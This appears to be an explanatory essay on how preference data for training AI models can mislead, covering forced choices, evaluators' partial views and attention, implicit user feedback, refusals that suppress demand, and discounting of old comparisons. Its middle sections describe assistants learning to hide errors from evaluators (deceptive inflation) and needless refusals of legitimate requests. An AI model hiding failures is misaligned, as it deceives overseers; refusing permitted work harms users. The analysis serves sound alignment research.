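Many companies collect new comparisons of the current model's answers. Raheja and Pochhi explain that the starting data can then be less varied than when training once on a fixed set, because the model can come across better answers during training. But the model can only find answers that it sometimes gives. As with a recommender retrained on clicks on its own recommendations, later rounds may contain even less evidence about whatever the first round missed.

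### Two bad answers

An evaluator who must choose between two bad answers will pick the less bad one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof by Skalse and colleagues that even unlimited comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, because adding five points to every answer's score would leave all the choices the same.

Suppose one pair of answers has scores of −3 and −2, and another has scores of 2 and 3. If evaluators can also choose "neither", which has a score of zero, they would tend to choose it for the first pair but not for the second.

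| | Worse answer | Better answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pair, forced choice | 26.9% | 73.1% | – |
| Good pair, forced choice | 26.9% | 73.1% | – |
| Bad pair, "neither" allowed | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| Good pair, "neither" allowed | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |

"Neither" is like the no-purchase option in a shop. The missing constant does not matter if the company only wants to choose among these answers. It matters if the assistant could instead do something that was not in the comparisons, such as admit that it doesn't know, ask a question or refer the user to a professional.

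Forced choices also don't show whether a model's answers have improved over time. If raters chose between two bad answers last year and two good ones this year, the results can be identical. Having raters compare this year's answers with last year's would reveal the difference.

### Evaluators who can't see what matters

An evaluator may see only part of what an assistant did. Suppose the assistant can try to install a program, and the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. If the log the evaluator reads doesn't mention the program, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure and that it never tried, so she values such a log at −3.

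| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | 1.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −3 |

Her choices will train the assistant to hide errors, although showing them is better for her.

This example follows one that Lang and colleagues used in 2024 to study what RLHF does when evaluators have a partial view. Their main result uses the fact that how good an assistant looks equals how good it is, plus the average amount by which evaluators overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. So if an assistant is worse than the best one but looks better, evaluators must overestimate it more or underestimate it less, on average, than they do the best one. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, because in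 the second the assistant gives up real value to make a good impression. For example, an evaluator may distrust silent logs so much that the assistant learns to print long reports that she would rather not read. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view.

They also considered whether knowing what evaluators see and believe makes it possible to recover what the evaluators want. Sometimes it does. But in the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The evaluators' choices therefore can't be used to value the two kinds of success separately, and some errors in the scores remain possible. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best behavior, while training that accounted for the evaluators' partial view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck.

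They also cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behavior can emerge when evaluators see only part of the record or have little time. Later work has looked for remedies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests, for the simplest case, training the reward model on only what the evaluator saw, so that the training does not assume she knew more than she did. *RLHS* (2025) addresses a different problem, that advice may turn out better or worse than it first seemed, by simulating the consequences before asking for feedback. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the analysis of partial views to AI agents whose work is too long for people to check in full.

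### Evaluators who don't notice what matters

Even when everything is on the screen, evaluators can overlook a mistake. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model. If $\Delta$ is how much better one answer is by the standard a careful evaluator would apply, the log-odds of choosing it are

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is how much attention the evaluator gives to the difference, and $\eta$ covers habits such as favoring the first answer or a familiar format.

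With $\eta$ at zero, 55% of people choose the better answer when the difference is 0.2 and attention is full ($\beta=1$). The same share choose it when the difference is 2 and attention is 0.1. In Xing's terms, the first choice is hard because the answers are close, and the second because the difference is hidden. The comparisons alone don't show which case applies. If the company then gave evaluators a tool that made the hidden difference obvious, the share choosing the better answer in the second case would rise from 55% to 88%. Anyone who saw only the choices could mistake this for a change in preference.

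Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose careful evaluators would rank A above B and B above C. In practice, 60% choose A over B and 60% choose A over C, but 88% choose B over C because C's mistake is easy to see next to B. A majority gets every pair right. Yet if each pair is equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, because B's large win over C raises its score. Collecting more votes would make the scores more precise but would not correct the ranking. Even when the model fits, cutting attention to a tenth means roughly a hundred times as many votes are needed to tell which answer is better.

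Xing looked for such patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. No single set of scores fitted the 15,001 votes studied, and chance would produce a misfit that large less than 1% of the time. The misfit was small, however, and could come from combining people with different tastes as well as from uneven attention. Xing also left out ties, which made up 31% of all votes. A plain tie does not show whether a voter found both answers good, both bad or too hard to tell apart.

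### Feedback in ordinary chats

Companies can also learn from what users do after reading an answer, such as copying it, complaining or leaving. This feedback costs little to collect, but it is ambiguous in the same way as a missing click. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat copying as dependent on both whether the user liked the answer and whether she was inclined to copy. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good reply in a casual conversation.

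Suppose users like 80% of an assistant's factual answers and 80% of its conversational ones. They copy half of the factual answers they like and 5% of the conversational ones they like, so the copying rates in the log are 40% and 4%. Among the answers that nobody copied, users liked 67% of the factual ones and 79% of the conversational ones, so counting every uncopied answer as a failure would misjudge most of them. If the assistant's work shifted from facts toward conversation, copying would fall even though users liked its answers just as often.

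Wang and colleagues' method jointly estimates whether users like an answer and how inclined they are to copy it, then uses both estimates to calculate how likely it is that a user liked each answer they didn't copy. They prove that the method is unbiased if these probabilities are correct, but the copying rate alone isn't enough to check them. They tested the method on datasets of explicit ratings and simulated who would give feedback, so the results don't show how well it would work on real users.

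Users' words reveal more, but they can also mislead. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models directly on follow-up messages, such as a user's complaint that they had asked for only a yes or no. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' complaints improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Praise was also a doubtful guide, since the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request.

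Many users end a chat without comment. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that a person may leave because she got what she wanted or because she gave up, and the transcript often can't show which. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when she can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. It also notes that politeness affects what people do less than what they say. If a customer thanks an assistant and then buys nothing, the lack of a purchase is more informative than the thanks.

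### Requests that users stop making

Comparisons also depend on which requests they cover, and the company often draws these from its chat logs. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 requests a month, 100 of them for help with tax forms, which it refuses. If half the people it refuses each month never ask again, and other requests stay constant, it gets 50 tax requests in the second month and about 12 in the fourth. Tax forms fall from 10% of the log to 1.4%, although just as many people want help with them. If the company trains on a sample of the log, it will give tax forms less and less weight. The same could happen with anything the assistant does badly.

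*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) provides direct evidence for the first step. It compares nearly identical requests that a model refused on one occasion and answered on another, partly by chance. Thirteen combinations of a model and a chat log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The comparison assumes that nothing else about the prompts affected both whether the model refused and whether the user continued.

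Some users who sent another message were just retrying the refused request, so a further message is not always a good sign. The study also covers only the next message, so it can't show whether people come back later with the same request. Kireyev cites earlier work by Li and colleagues in which about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot followed a single failure to make progress. But those failures may not have caused the departures, and leaving a chatbot is different from dropping one kind of request.

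Early failures could keep people from using an AI system for tasks it does well. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students soon learned to predict refusals, and that some rephrased the request while others left. People also generalize from failures. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), one participant assumed that a model would do badly on a question because it resembled another that people could answer by searching online. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people's belief that an AI system would be right best predicted whether they handed it a decision.

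Researchers found a possible example of such hidden demand while preparing *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of assistants that promise to do something later. They searched two large chat logs for requests that invite such promises and found none they could use, but a collection of commands to voice assistants supplied 114. Perhaps people don't ask chatbots for reminders because they have learned that chatbots can't give them, or the people who talk to voice assistants may want different things.

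None of these studies follows people for months to see whether refusals make them stop making a kind of request they still care about. The claim that this happens still rests on an analogy with stockouts. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of responses in two public logs were refusals, but this doesn't rule the claim out. The low rate could mean that refusals hardly matter or that users have stopped making requests that would be refused.

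A change in the log can also come from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Most of this shift came from new users who differed from the earlier ones. The researchers also followed about 12,000 users and found that individuals had changed very little, so the overall shift doesn't show that people had come to want different things from AI.

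### Giving less weight to old comparisons

If people's preferences change, old comparisons can teach a model what they used to want. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, therefore give recent comparisons more weight. If person $i$ preferred answer $a_i$ to $a_i'$ at time $t_i$, and the present is $T$, their method chooses the scores that minimize

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log P(a_i\succ a_i'),$$

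where $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. The method applies this idea to DPO, so it needs no separate reward model.

Son and colleagues tested the method by changing the source of the labels partway through the data, suddenly or gradually. When the change came late and affected most labels, the method predicted current choices up to 20% more accurately than ordinary DPO. When the source didn't change, it did about as well as ordinary DPO. In the tests with a change, what the model should learn really had changed. The theory also assumes that there are comparisons from every period and that the answers are varied enough to learn from.

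The discount causes trouble when the only change is in what evaluators can see. Suppose they compare an accurate answer with a confident but wrong one. For 70 weeks they have the source documents beside them, and 80% choose the accurate answer. Then the company removes the documents to save time. Evaluators still want accuracy as much as before, but for the next 30 weeks only 40% choose the accurate answer, because the other sounds better.

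| Weight given to past comparisons | Estimated share who prefer the accurate answer |
|---|---|
| All 100 weeks equally | 68% |
| Discount with $\gamma=0.95$ per week | 48% |

The discounted estimate reverses the ranking because it discards most of the evidence from evaluators who could check. If the documents had arrived in week 71 instead, the discount would have helped, but only because the better evidence happened to be newer.

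Discounting older comparisons can also weaken evidence that nothing contradicts. Suppose evaluators made ten comparisons a week involving a certain style of answer for 70 weeks, and then the company stopped the model from using that style. By week 100, those 700 comparisons count only as much as 42 new ones. Evaluators' preferences for that style may not have changed, but the estimate of them is much less certain.

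Repeated training can weaken what a model learned earlier, even without a discount. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) notes that training a model on one set of preferences after another can make it forget earlier ones, though earlier studies suggest that the loss is often moderate and depends on the task. *LifeAlign* (2025) tries to protect earlier preferences by keeping them in a memory, but this can also preserve preferences that people no longer have. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) treats how far new preferences should override old ones as a central question in this kind of training. A comparison's age isn't enough to answer it, because the company also needs to know what evaluators could see and choose at the time.

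### What to record and test

Most of the missing information is easy to describe.

| What to record | What it can reveal | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers offered, and what evaluators could see and check | Whether the conditions changed | Repeat old comparisons under the old conditions |
| Whether "neither" answer was good enough | Pairs in which both answers were bad | Compare new answers with old ones |
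| Refused requests | Demand that the assistant turns away | Announce that it can now help, and see whether requests return |
| Abandoned requests | Failures that left no complaint | Ask a few users soon afterward whether they got what they needed |
| Some answers from outside the current model | Good answers that it never gives | Add answers by people or other models to randomly chosen comparisons |

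Repeating old comparisons is the closest equivalent to putting the rye back on the shelf. In the example with the source documents, the company could return the documents to the same evaluators and repeat 200 of the old comparisons. If the evaluators again choose the accurate answer about 80% of the time, their preferences have not changed. If they choose it only 40% of the time, a change in preference becomes much more likely, although they may also have learned something new.

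People do not always answer the same question the same way, so a test for changed preferences needs to measure ordinary inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. A company can repeat questions within a session and again months later. If people contradict themselves more across months than within a session, only the extra disagreement suggests a lasting change.

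A drawback of offering "neither" is that only 16% of evaluators say which answer was better in the bad pair above. The company can avoid this by asking which answer is better and whether that answer is good enough to use. Only a small share of comparisons need to include an outside answer. If 5% of 10,000 comparisons do, evaluators will judge 500 outside answers. If the outside answers keep winning, the model is missing something that people want.

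### Objections

One objection is cost. Logging refusals is cheap, and Kireyev puts the price of labeling them at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. Showing evaluators the source documents costs much more because they need time to read them. A company could show the documents for a random sample of comparisons and use the results to estimate how much evaluators miss when they judge quickly without them.

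Privacy is a harder problem. To learn whether people stop asking for something, a company has to link each person's requests over months, and the requests an assistant refuses are often sensitive. Hicke and Tomlinson worked with anonymous identifiers, removed personal details and reported only figures that combined more than 200 users. They could not release the Copilot data, so outsiders can't check those results directly. They also analyzed a public log that identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, but several people can share an address. A panel of volunteers would raise fewer privacy concerns, but volunteers may differ from other users.

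Recording refused requests also raises a safety objection, because some are for help that an assistant should not give. But recording a request does not commit the company to granting it, and the record is most useful for finding legitimate requests that the assistant refuses by mistake. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, found that such refusals were among their main frustrations.

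Finally, some researchers think preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an assistant should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes in moral judgment that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or distraction, but choices alone don't show which of these caused a change.

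Better records can't show which of these views is right. But a company that trains an assistant to meet a standard such as accuracy still relies on evaluators to apply that standard, and they can judge only what they see. Even a company that checks outcomes still needs to ask people what they wanted. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested assistants on simulated users with different needs, such as a customer who doubts herself and wants reassurance. In 44% of the 4,594 conversations where the assistant completed the task, it left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet.
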